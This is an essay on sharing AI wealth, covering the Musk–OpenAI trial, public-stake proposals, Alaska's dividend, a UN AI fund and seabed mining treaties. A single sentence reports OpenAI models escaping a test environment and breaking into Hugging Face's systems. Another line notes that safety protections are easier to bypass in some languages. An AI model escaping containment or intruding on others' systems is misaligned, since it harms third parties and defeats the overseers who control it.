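Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in California in April 2026. On May 18 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit barred both claims before the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

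The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. The judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding, which will make an appeal harder. In this case a time limit, which would help protect a windfall clause from shareholders, protected the company from someone who said he was trying to enforce a promise.

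Enforcement now rests mainly with the two attorneys general, and the early record is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that the company had not resisted. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the events leading up to this incident may have breached the condition on safety decisions. It found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own to oversee the company. As of September, OpenAI had not named the second separate director, due by late October.

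On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation will keep its power to appoint directors, and the safety committee its rights, after the sale. Issuing new shares would also dilute the foundation's 26% stake. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give shares to the US government, and issuing extra shares for that gift would dilute the stake too. If OpenAI instead took the gift out of the foundation's holding, the foundation alone would bear the cost.

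Even the Charter's status has become uncertain. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that leave out the promise to stop competing and help a rival, according to a news story reposted by Index.vn. In September, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website and still included the promise. The attorneys general made the company adopt the Charter as a set of principles, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be more binding.

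### Two promises at Anthropic

Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He named no recipients, set no deadline, and did not say that the founders had signed anything binding.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $965 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). If each of the seven founders owned 2%, they would together have about $135 billion and would owe about $108 billion, roughly twice the value of the stake planned for the company's own Public Benefit Fund.

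A court could enforce the pledge only if a charity came forward as the one promised the money, and a pledge to give to good causes in general doesn't promise money to any particular charity. A founder who kept the fortune for 40 years, or decided that the best cause was another company, would probably face nothing worse than embarrassment. The founders could fix this at any time by irrevocably giving shares to a charity. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position in this one respect because it already owns its shares.

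The pledge also lets the founders choose who benefits from the 80% of their wealth that they give away, and they may still control the company that produced it.

Anthropic also promised, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

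That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023. Since then, it had come to have more to lose by stopping, because it had become one of the leading companies in a much faster race. The company broke no rule by changing the policy, since its board could amend it after consulting a trust that Anthropic had set up to protect its mission. It would have been more honest to make a promise from the start that held only while rivals did the same, and Anthropic could have asked rivals to sign it.

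## Public stakes in AI companies: the American proposals of 2026

Unlike the beneficiary of a windfall clause, a shareholder owns something valuable before any windfall arrives and may be able to vote. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic all suggested giving the American public a stake in AI companies, but they disagreed about how large it should be and who should hold it.

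Shares have weaknesses too. An owner of 5% cannot make a company pay dividends, and the stake shrinks whenever the company issues shares to others. If a government holds the shares for the public, the public has to trust the government to pass the money on.

### The rival plans

Sam Altman of OpenAI has favoured public shareholding for years. In a 2021 essay, he proposed that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year to an "American Equity Fund", which would pay every adult in cash and stock, as Diamant recounts in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a paper calling for a Public Wealth Fund, but did not specify how the fund would initially be financed, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

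In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same percentage into a fund like Alaska's, but no other company had said it would. A one-time transfer of 5% is about what the levy in his 2021 essay would have collected in two years.

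Sanders would take ten times as much and make it compulsory. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly as cheques to the public.

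Trump prefers voluntary deals. On June 5, hours after his former AI adviser David Sacks attacked Sanders's plan, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The government already owned part of roughly 20 companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel.

Anthropic favours individual accounts. On July 4 the government launched Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Anthropic's (2026) policy framework, published in June, would gradually open such accounts to all working-age adults and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move house. The framework also lists a "digital dividend", funded by taxes on the digital sector, as one possible response to unprecedented unemployment, but Anthropic says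 it is not yet ready to advocate it. In October the company promised 5% of its own shares to a Public Benefit Fund. This would be a private gift, so it would not require action by Congress.

Other politicians would rather tax AI companies than have the public own stakes in them. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would apply if AI causes mass unemployment. It would tax either the companies' revenue or their tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. This would not change who owns the companies, but somebody would have to decide whether AI had caused the job losses.

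By December 2026 none of these plans appears to have produced a law or put shares of an AI developer in a national fund. Sanders's bill was still in the Senate Finance Committee in August, and he was its only sponsor, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). OpenAI's plan would probably also need an act of Congress.

### What each American would receive

Sanders's office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies it covers are worth about $14 trillion. The table applies his 5% yearly payout to several plans and divides the money among 340 million Americans. For Anthropic, it uses the $965 billion valuation from the company's filing to go public.

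| Plan | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives 5% | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic each give 5% | $91 billion | $4.5 billion | $13 |
| Every company in Sanders's bill gives 5% | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| Every company in Sanders's bill gives 50% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

At the companies' current value, none of these proposals would replace a wage. To pay every American $20,000 a year, Sanders's fund would need $136 trillion, so the companies would have to become about 19 times more valuable. That is conceivable if machines do nearly all the work, and the payments would then rise without any new negotiation. For 5% stakes to pay as much, the companies would have to become more than 190 times more valuable.

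It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that the fund could not sell its shares and that the bill does not explain how the fund would pay the 5%. Companies pay dividends to all shareholders, so the fund, with half of the shares, could collect $350 billion only if the companies paid out $700 billion. Many of them are spending everything they earn on growth, and OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The commission could use its votes to demand dividends, but that would leave less money for research and data centres. If Congress instead let the fund sell 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% within ten years.

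Individual accounts would be slow to produce much money. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $3,400 in 18. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

### What the stock tax would cost investors

Under Sanders's bill, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Each existing share would then represent half as much of the company. Axios objects that many of the losers would be ordinary people with pension savings. But the fund would be worth about $20,600 per American, so people with less than roughly $41,000 invested in these companies would gain more than they lost if the fund lasted. Most Americans probably have less than that invested, since the richest tenth own 93% of all shares.

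A tax that companies pay only once need not discourage new projects, because the public would share in the costs as well as the gains. But the bill would also give the government half of any shares a company issued later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has already paid the tax and then raises $10 billion from a new investor, so that it is worth $110 billion. The government's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, although it has put in nothing. The new investor holds $10 billion, so the other private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. They would gain only if the project funded by the new money were worth more than twice what it cost. Congress could fix this by making the government pay for its new shares.

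The $200 million threshold causes a similar problem. A company that crosses it loses half its equity at once, whereas under the brackets of a windfall clause, a company that earns more always keeps more. A founder with $190 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing or sell the business. The bill would still tax an American company that moved its headquarters abroad but kept its managers or most of its shareholders, but it would do little about a company that started abroad.

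A court might also strike the tax down. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and judges may not accept that a levy of half a company is only a tax.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska committed to saving part of its oil revenue before most of it arrived. The state had collected $900 million from selling oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976, a year before the Trans-Alaska Pipeline opened, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state can invest the principal but cannot spend it without another amendment, which requires two thirds of each legislative chamber and a majority of voters. The legislature may spend the earnings, and since 1982 it has used part of them to pay an equal yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in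 Alaska for at least a full calendar year.

The principal has survived. The fund now holds more than $89 billion, or around $120,000 per resident.

The dividend has fared worse. State law sets it by a formula based on five years of earnings, but in 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it. Alaskans received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator sued, and in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not guarantee anyone a payment. The legislature must approve the dividend every year, and the governor may veto it.

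Since 2018 the legislature has also used the fund to pay for ordinary government, drawing roughly 5% of its value a year. Spending more of that money on schools and roads leaves less for the dividend. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982 but worth less than a third as much after inflation. Dividing 5% of the fund equally would have given each resident about $6,000.

Alaska's constitution protected the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend, which voters tried to defend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. Legislators still refused to pay the full formula, because doing so would have meant cutting services or bringing back an income tax.

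Under Sanders's bill, even the principal would lack that protection. A later Congress could abolish the fund by passing an ordinary law, or keep it and stop sending the cheques. The bill already allows the payout to go to health care, education and housing instead. Shares in individual accounts would be harder to take back, because each would belong to a particular person who would notice the loss. But their owners could sell them, and anyone who sold before a windfall would have no claim to it.

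The idea is popular for now. In June 2026 Verasight, a polling company, asked Americans about requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and nearly seven in ten were in favour. Support was 64% when it told them that Sanders backed the proposal. Diamant, who reported the results, paraphrased the question. Support might well have been lower if the question had mentioned pension savings or political control of the companies.

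### Would a shareholder regulate strictly?

When news of OpenAI's offer came out, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that a stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Investors who spoke to Axios suspected a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own failure to make a profit.

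The government already has a financial interest in these companies, because it takes 21% of most corporate profits in tax. A 5% stake would entitle it to only about another 4% of profits. But a share price is more visible than future tax receipts. Intel's shares rose nearly 400% in the year after the government took its stake, and Trump pointed to that deal when he said he "should be a stockbroker". A president this interested in share prices would notice if a safety rule made an AI company's shares fall.

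With a 50% stake, the government would bear half of whatever a safety rule cost shareholders, and part of the loss would come out of voters' yearly cheques. In the Verasight poll, 81% also wanted the government to be able to block AI systems that it considers too risky. They might feel differently if blocking a system cut their dividend. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, an essay on Schneier on Security, makes a similar objection, though it does not oppose taking shares outright. It warns that public ownership would tempt the government to remove regulations that hinder the companies.

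Sanders's bill partly addresses this. The fund's representatives on company boards would have to put goals such as public safety and worker welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The bill also bars using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. These rules would help, but the commission would also have to promote "financial solvency", and its members would know that the public expected money from the fund.

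Norway largely avoids the conflict. Its oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, invests only abroad, so Norwegian regulators rarely oversee a company that the fund owns. The United States cannot copy this, because most of the companies whose profits it wants to share are American.

### Who would control the votes

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so his bill gives the fund votes as well as money. Because the tax applies to every class of stock, the fund would receive half of any special shares that give founders extra votes. With half the votes, it could block any shareholder decision but could not outvote all the other owners combined. But many small shareholders do not vote, so the fund would win almost every time.

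The seven commissioners would therefore have great power over every large AI company in the country. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Sacks warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, adds that US law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but its representatives would all pursue the same goals.

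Supporters reply that a few unelected executives already have this power. LPE Project, a site about law and political economy, welcomes the board seats as a way to give the public a voice alongside private investors. This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but a weaker one for a single national commission. A president who gained control of the commission would command both the army and the companies that could automate it, which would make it much harder to keep power divided.

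The fund could hold non-voting shares and leave safety to ordinary law. That would reduce the danger, but the public would receive a dividend without having any say in the company. Individual accounts could spread the votes among millions of people, though their influence would depend on the type of share. Hoffman (2026) reports in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* that Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, plans to give one share each to more than two million children. Each of these shares carries one vote, while Shotwell, Elon Musk and other executives own shares that carry more.

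### People outside the United States

Sanders argues that the public deserves a stake because AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. Most of humanity lives outside the United States and would get nothing from his fund. Anthropic says it intends its principles to be global, but its proposed accounts are for Americans.

Some foreigners would lose money. Norway's oil fund has large holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which Axios expects the bill to cover. If the US government took half of the two companies' AI businesses, part of Norway's pension savings would go towards cheques for Americans.

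Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes instead that one or more private companies develop AGI under safety rules set by the host government, with shares open to people and governments anywhere. A country that fears being left out could buy a stake rather than rely on others' generosity. The host would promise not to seize investors' property. Bostrom thinks the model has many flaws but is more practical than creating a new international project, especially if AGI is close, because the companies and stock markets already exist.

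People need money to invest. An equal slice of today's $14 trillion would cost about $1,700 for each person on Earth, more than a year's income for the poorest. Governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf, but at prices that already reflect investors' hopes for AGI. Under the American plans, the public would receive its shares without buying them.

Foreign shareholders would also depend on American law. Bostrom's model works only if governments are prevented from making seizures such as a 50% stock tax, and the fear of one could keep foreign investors away. A government can also block a foreign owner's access to an asset without changing who legally owns it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. A country whose only claim on AGI was a block of American shares would have to trust the United States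 not to freeze them, when the United States might no longer need anything from that country.

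## Global funds to share AI benefits between countries

The American plans would send nearly all their money to Americans. Since 2024, United Nations officials have been promoting a fund for people elsewhere, or at least for those in the poorest countries. Such a fund is a form of benefit sharing, which means giving people or countries that do not control advanced AI a share of its profits, use or ownership. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have paid into the fund.

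### What countries could share

The easiest thing to share is access to AI systems and the computers that run them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes several ways to do it. Rich governments could pay for developers in poor countries to use cloud computing, or build a shared computing centre, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. Companies could charge less in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

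Markets may spread access to AI without much help. Prices have been falling, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free Llama models. But about a third of humanity has no reliable internet connection, and a provider can withdraw access to its cloud computers at any time.

Money is more flexible than access to AI, because recipients can spend it on clinics or roads if they need those more. Rich countries could tax AI profits and increase their foreign aid. A group of governments could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad, though someone would have to fund the purchase. Dennis and colleagues like this idea because the shares would probably gain value in the same circumstances that put people out of work.

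Markets are least likely to spread ownership and control. A country could use excellent AI for decades without any influence over the people who run it. Voting shares, or a seat where governments make the rules, could give it some influence. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, the G7 countries all took part in each of seven international AI governance initiatives, while 118 countries took part in none. One proposal for a jointly owned AGI project would reserve equity for countries outside it, but the UN fund would offer nothing similar.

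### What the United Nations proposed

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed the fund in September 2024, in *Governing AI for Humanity*. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, it would collect donations from governments and private groups and spend them in countries with few resources for AI. The stated aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", so the advisers wanted a minimum for everyone, not equal shares.

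Later that month the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisers' idea into account, rather than creating the fund themselves. Asking only for voluntary options ruled out compulsory payments before anyone had discussed amounts. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, a page for tracking the compact, lists the request as a completed milestone because it required only a report.

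Guterres delivered that report in July 2025. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, with hardly any AI activity, to tier 4, where companies build leading models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0, helping each country obtain some computing power, collect data in local languages, adapt existing models, train people and write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

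Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. The fund could close once it had met its goals. That makes sense for a training and equipment programme, but a fund meant to divide the proceeds of AGI would need to be open when they arrived.

Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money. Large technology platforms might contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. The report cites as encouraging examples an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency, and the funds that many countries use to extend telephone and internet service. These are poor evidence that a voluntary scheme would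 work, because governments generally make such charges compulsory.

A steering committee would run the fund, and independent experts would assess each investment. The committee would include representatives of donors, UN agencies, recipients and other groups. Recipients would therefore have some say over how the fund spent its money, but none over the companies and governments that develop AI.

### What had happened by late 2026

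In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly encouraged partnerships on AI training and computing and promised to use existing UN mechanisms to support them. The paragraphs on AI in the text it adopted do not mention a new fund.

Guterres tried again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. He named no donors in his speech (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*), but he reported that countries had agreed to form a network for exchanging help with AI skills.

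In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for "the proposed Global Fund on AI" to be established. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw growing agreement that sustained investment was essential, but this agreement doesn't oblige anyone to invest. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

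Governments are interested in AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But that month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A UN fund financed by AI companies is probably close to what he was warning against, and the United States would be the most obvious large donor.

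The delay does harm even if AI keeps getting cheaper. In November 2026 a UN scientific panel found that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. AI systems perform much worse in many languages that are scarce online, and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of those languages. The panel's findings support the UN's plan to pay for skills and local data as well as computers.

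### Small sums beside the AI companies' spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to company figures that Fortune reported in October. The table shows how long the four companies would take, at that rate, to spend sums that governments and international bodies have paid, promised or sought. The two American figures come from Dennis and colleagues, and the others from the UN's 2025 report and Guterres's speech.

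| Programme | Amount | Time the four companies would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| US export finance for AI purchases abroad, January 2020 to September 2023 | $8 million | 6 minutes |
| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | 71 minutes |
| UN fund for AI (target) | $3 billion | A day and a half |
| AI fund for Africa, announced in 2025 | $60 billion | 30 days |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, all payments since 2002 | $65 billion | 32 days |

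The African fund looks like an exception, but the United Nations report warns that several recent announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from.

If the UN divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries it classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million. OpenAI used an estimated $78 million of computing to train GPT-4, released in 2023. With $33 million, a country could, for example, adapt free models for its farmers and nurses, but it could not join the leading developers.

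More importantly, the fund would have no claim on future profits. If the AI companies' earnings grew a hundredfold, a windfall clause would collect more money and a block of shares would gain value, but the UN fund would stay at $3 billion. It would finance AI capacity today without changing how post-AGI wealth is divided.

### Why states would share, and the risks

Dennis and colleagues find that many poorer countries want both economic growth and what the paper calls technological self-determination, the ability to develop and regulate AI according to their own needs. Their governments have reason to hurry, because cheap machine labour could remove the advantage that low wages now give their industries.

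Some donors would share out of concern for poor people, while others would want something in return, such as customers for their companies or votes in international negotiations. The United States could reward countries that help it keep advanced chips from China, and China offers poorer countries AI infrastructure and products under its governance initiative.

A donor could also use benefits to improve safety, for example by offering AI systems to countries that accept common safety rules and agree not to pass on dangerous models. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. Such conditions can fail, though. In the same era, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

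Advanced AI might help a country that receives it, or someone who steals it from that country, to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it.

Sharing technology can also make a race more dangerous. A country far behind the leaders may decide that competing is not worthwhile. If the leaders then give it chips and training methods, it may have a realistic chance of winning and join the race. The leaders would have more reason to neglect safety because their lead would be smaller. Sharing the winnings should make the race safer, as a large enough windfall clause would. Donors worried about a race should therefore prefer to share money, though a recipient could spend some of it on chips.

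Donors can limit misuse by keeping a model on their own computers and letting other countries use it over the internet. Cloud companies could also check whether customers are training dangerous systems. But these controls give the donor a way to threaten the recipient. A country that has rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign AI system will find it hard to refuse the donor's demands. If the donor withdraws the system, the country may be worse off than if it had never accepted it. A powerful state could also restrict a technology that poorer countries would otherwise have bought freely, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

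For now, Dennis and colleagues recommend funding internet infrastructure and narrow AI applications, such as those that improve farming or health care. This seems like a good way to help people without spreading dangerous capabilities. But it gives recipients very little power over advanced AI, so it does not solve the problem of who will control AGI.

### The Cali Fund: a test of voluntary payment

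The Cali Fund collects voluntary payments from companies that profit from genetic data. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and companies use them to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. The countries where the organisms live often receive nothing. Developing countries have a similar complaint about AI companies, and the South Centre wants these countries to benefit fairly when developers use the countries' data to train AI.

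The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on its terms in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, and the fund opened in February 2025. They suggested that large users of genetic data pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The expected payers include makers of drugs, cosmetics, seeds and biotechnology. At least half the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities, who look after much of the world's biodiversity.

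Under this formula, a drug company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit would pay $100 million based on profit or $50 million based on revenue. Paying on revenue is cheaper for any company whose profit exceeds 10% of its revenue, so the most profitable companies would choose it.

Supporters hoped the fund would eventually raise more than $1 billion a year. In 2025 it appears to have received $1,000, from the start-up TierraViva AI.

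The most likely reason is that companies can use the data whether or not they pay. The governments wrote that companies "should" contribute but set no penalty for not paying. A company that paid would take on a cost that its competitors avoided and could still face separate charges under national laws on genetic resources. Drug companies' representatives criticised the terms from the start. The United States, home to many of the largest potential payers, never ratified the convention.

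An AI fund might do a little better, because activists could shame a few well-known AI developers more easily than thousands of seed and cosmetics firms. The Cali formula would also suit AI well. At 0.1% of revenue, ten technology companies with revenues of $300 billion each would pay a total of $3 billion a year, enough to meet the UN's target every year, and they would pay more as they grew. The formula would be of little use if companies could ignore it, but a government could make payment compulsory within its own borders.

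### What a treaty would change

Governments could instead sign a treaty with assessed contributions, under which a formula determines what each member owes. The law of the sea already obliges states to share some revenue from the seabed. If every country paid 0.1% of its national income into an AI fund, the fund would collect about $120 billion a year, forty times the UN's target. Contributions would grow tenfold if the world economy did, giving poor countries a claim that grew with the wealth from AGI.

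The claim would be worth much less if the countries that lead in AI did not join the treaty. For example, if one country outside the treaty produced 90% of the world's output after AGI, the treaty would apply to only the remaining 10%.

Even countries that join do not always pay. The UN funds its regular budget through assessed contributions, and a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. By the late 1990s the United States, the largest contributor, owed the UN more than $1 billion. It paid much of the debt after other members agreed in 2000 to lower the ceiling on its share of the budget from 25% to 22%. The obligation made a difference, since the United States did pay, but it used its debt to bargain for a lower rate. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have an even stronger bargaining position, and losing its vote might not matter to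 it.

Foreign aid has a similar record, though countries are not legally obliged to give it. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023.

AGI would weaken several of rich states' reasons for giving. A country whose workers can no longer sell their labour could buy little from them. The United States now needs the cooperation of Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to control the supply of advanced chips, but it would need them less if machines could build the whole supply chain at home. Most poor countries never had such leverage. Rich states might keep paying for longer to prevent pandemics or cyberattacks that could spread from abroad, though they might decide that better defences were cheaper.

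Generosity would still be a reason to give, and it would cost donors less. If the world economy became 100 times larger, contributions worth 0.3% of its output would come to $36 trillion a year, or more than $4,000 for every person alive. That could end extreme poverty, and donors would hardly notice the cost. In the past, however, donors' aid fell from about half a percent of national income in the early 1960s to 0.37% in 2023, even as their citizens became several times richer. A much smaller percentage of such a large economy would still be an enormous sum, but recipients would have no way to insist on it and would have to hope that donors stayed generous.

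In the United Nations report, Guterres suggested making some of the money available sooner by issuing bonds for AI similar to those used for vaccines. Since 2006 governments have made legally binding pledges to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasurer, arranges bonds backed by these pledges, and Gavi, an organisation that funds vaccination in poor countries, gets the proceeds at once. The donors repay the investors as their pledges fall due. In its first five years, the arrangement nearly doubled Gavi's funding.

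Borrowing against donors' pledges before AGI would mean that recipients already had the money by the time donors became tempted to break their promise. If a donor defaulted, investors would bear the loss, and they could probably put more pressure on it than a poor country could. Recipients could also invest part of the money in AI companies' shares, so that it grew with the industry. However, investors lend only what they expect to get back, so they would probably lend against a fixed annual payment from a government with good credit, but very little against its promise to share the wealth of an AGI that it might never build.

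## The deep seabed and outer space: resource treaties signed before extraction

States have agreed several times on rules for resources that nobody could yet reach. The deep seabed is the closest precedent for sharing the wealth from AGI, because states agreed that miners would owe the rest of the world money and technology. Negotiations began after a speech in 1967, and commercial mining had not started by December 2026.

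### The common heritage of mankind

Potato-sized lumps of rock called nodules lie on parts of the deep ocean floor and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a General Assembly committee that the nodules in the Pacific held enough copper to supply the world for 6,000 years, compared with 40 years for known deposits on land. He feared that the few countries with the technology to mine them would take them all. He proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind" and using the profits mainly to help poor countries.

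The United States supported the idea at first. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty under which miners would pay "substantial mineral royalties", partly to fund aid to developing countries. That December the General Assembly endorsed the common heritage principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. This early support fits the argument for agreeing early, since nobody yet knew who would mine or how much they would earn. But governments had agreed only on a principle, and took another twelve years to settle what miners would pay and what powers the international regulator would have.

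### What miners would have owed

Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers the deep seabed and created the International Seabed Authority, to which every party to the convention belongs. A private mining company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority.

Under the 1982 terms, a company could pay 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. A mine producing $1 billion of metals a year would have owed $50 million a year at first and $120 million later. Alternatively, the company could pay a smaller royalty plus 35% to 70% of its mining profits. Although these rates were high for a miner, a hundred such mines, all paying 12%, would raise only about $1.50 a year for each person alive today.

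The Authority would also own a mining company, the Enterprise, which would work on behalf of humanity. To secure sites for it, the negotiators borrowed the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a slice. Each applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would then reserve one half for the Enterprise or developing countries and leave the other to the applicant. Because the applicant did not know which half it would get, it had no reason to make one worse.

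Other provisions were more intrusive. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, miners had to sell it their own on fair commercial terms. A ceiling on output protected countries that mined nickel on land. Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. A conference held 15 years after mining began could eventually have changed the rules for everyone if three quarters of the members consented.

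### Why the United States refused

By 1982 American companies had helped to raise nodules in sea trials, and it was clearer who would be paying. The United States voted against the convention, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, while 130 countries voted for it. President Reagan refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Reagan objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on output and the possibility of amendments without American consent. Some of these objections were reasonable. Few companies, for example, would want to sell their best equipment to a competitor that their own government was helping to finance.

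Negotiators had meant the convention to be a package, in which naval powers would accept the seabed terms in return for secure rights of passage for their ships. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the navigation rules as established custom, which it could rely on without joining. It therefore got much of what the package offered without accepting the seabed terms. An agreement on AGI that offered a strong country some benefit in return for sharing would fail in the same way if the country could get that benefit without sharing.

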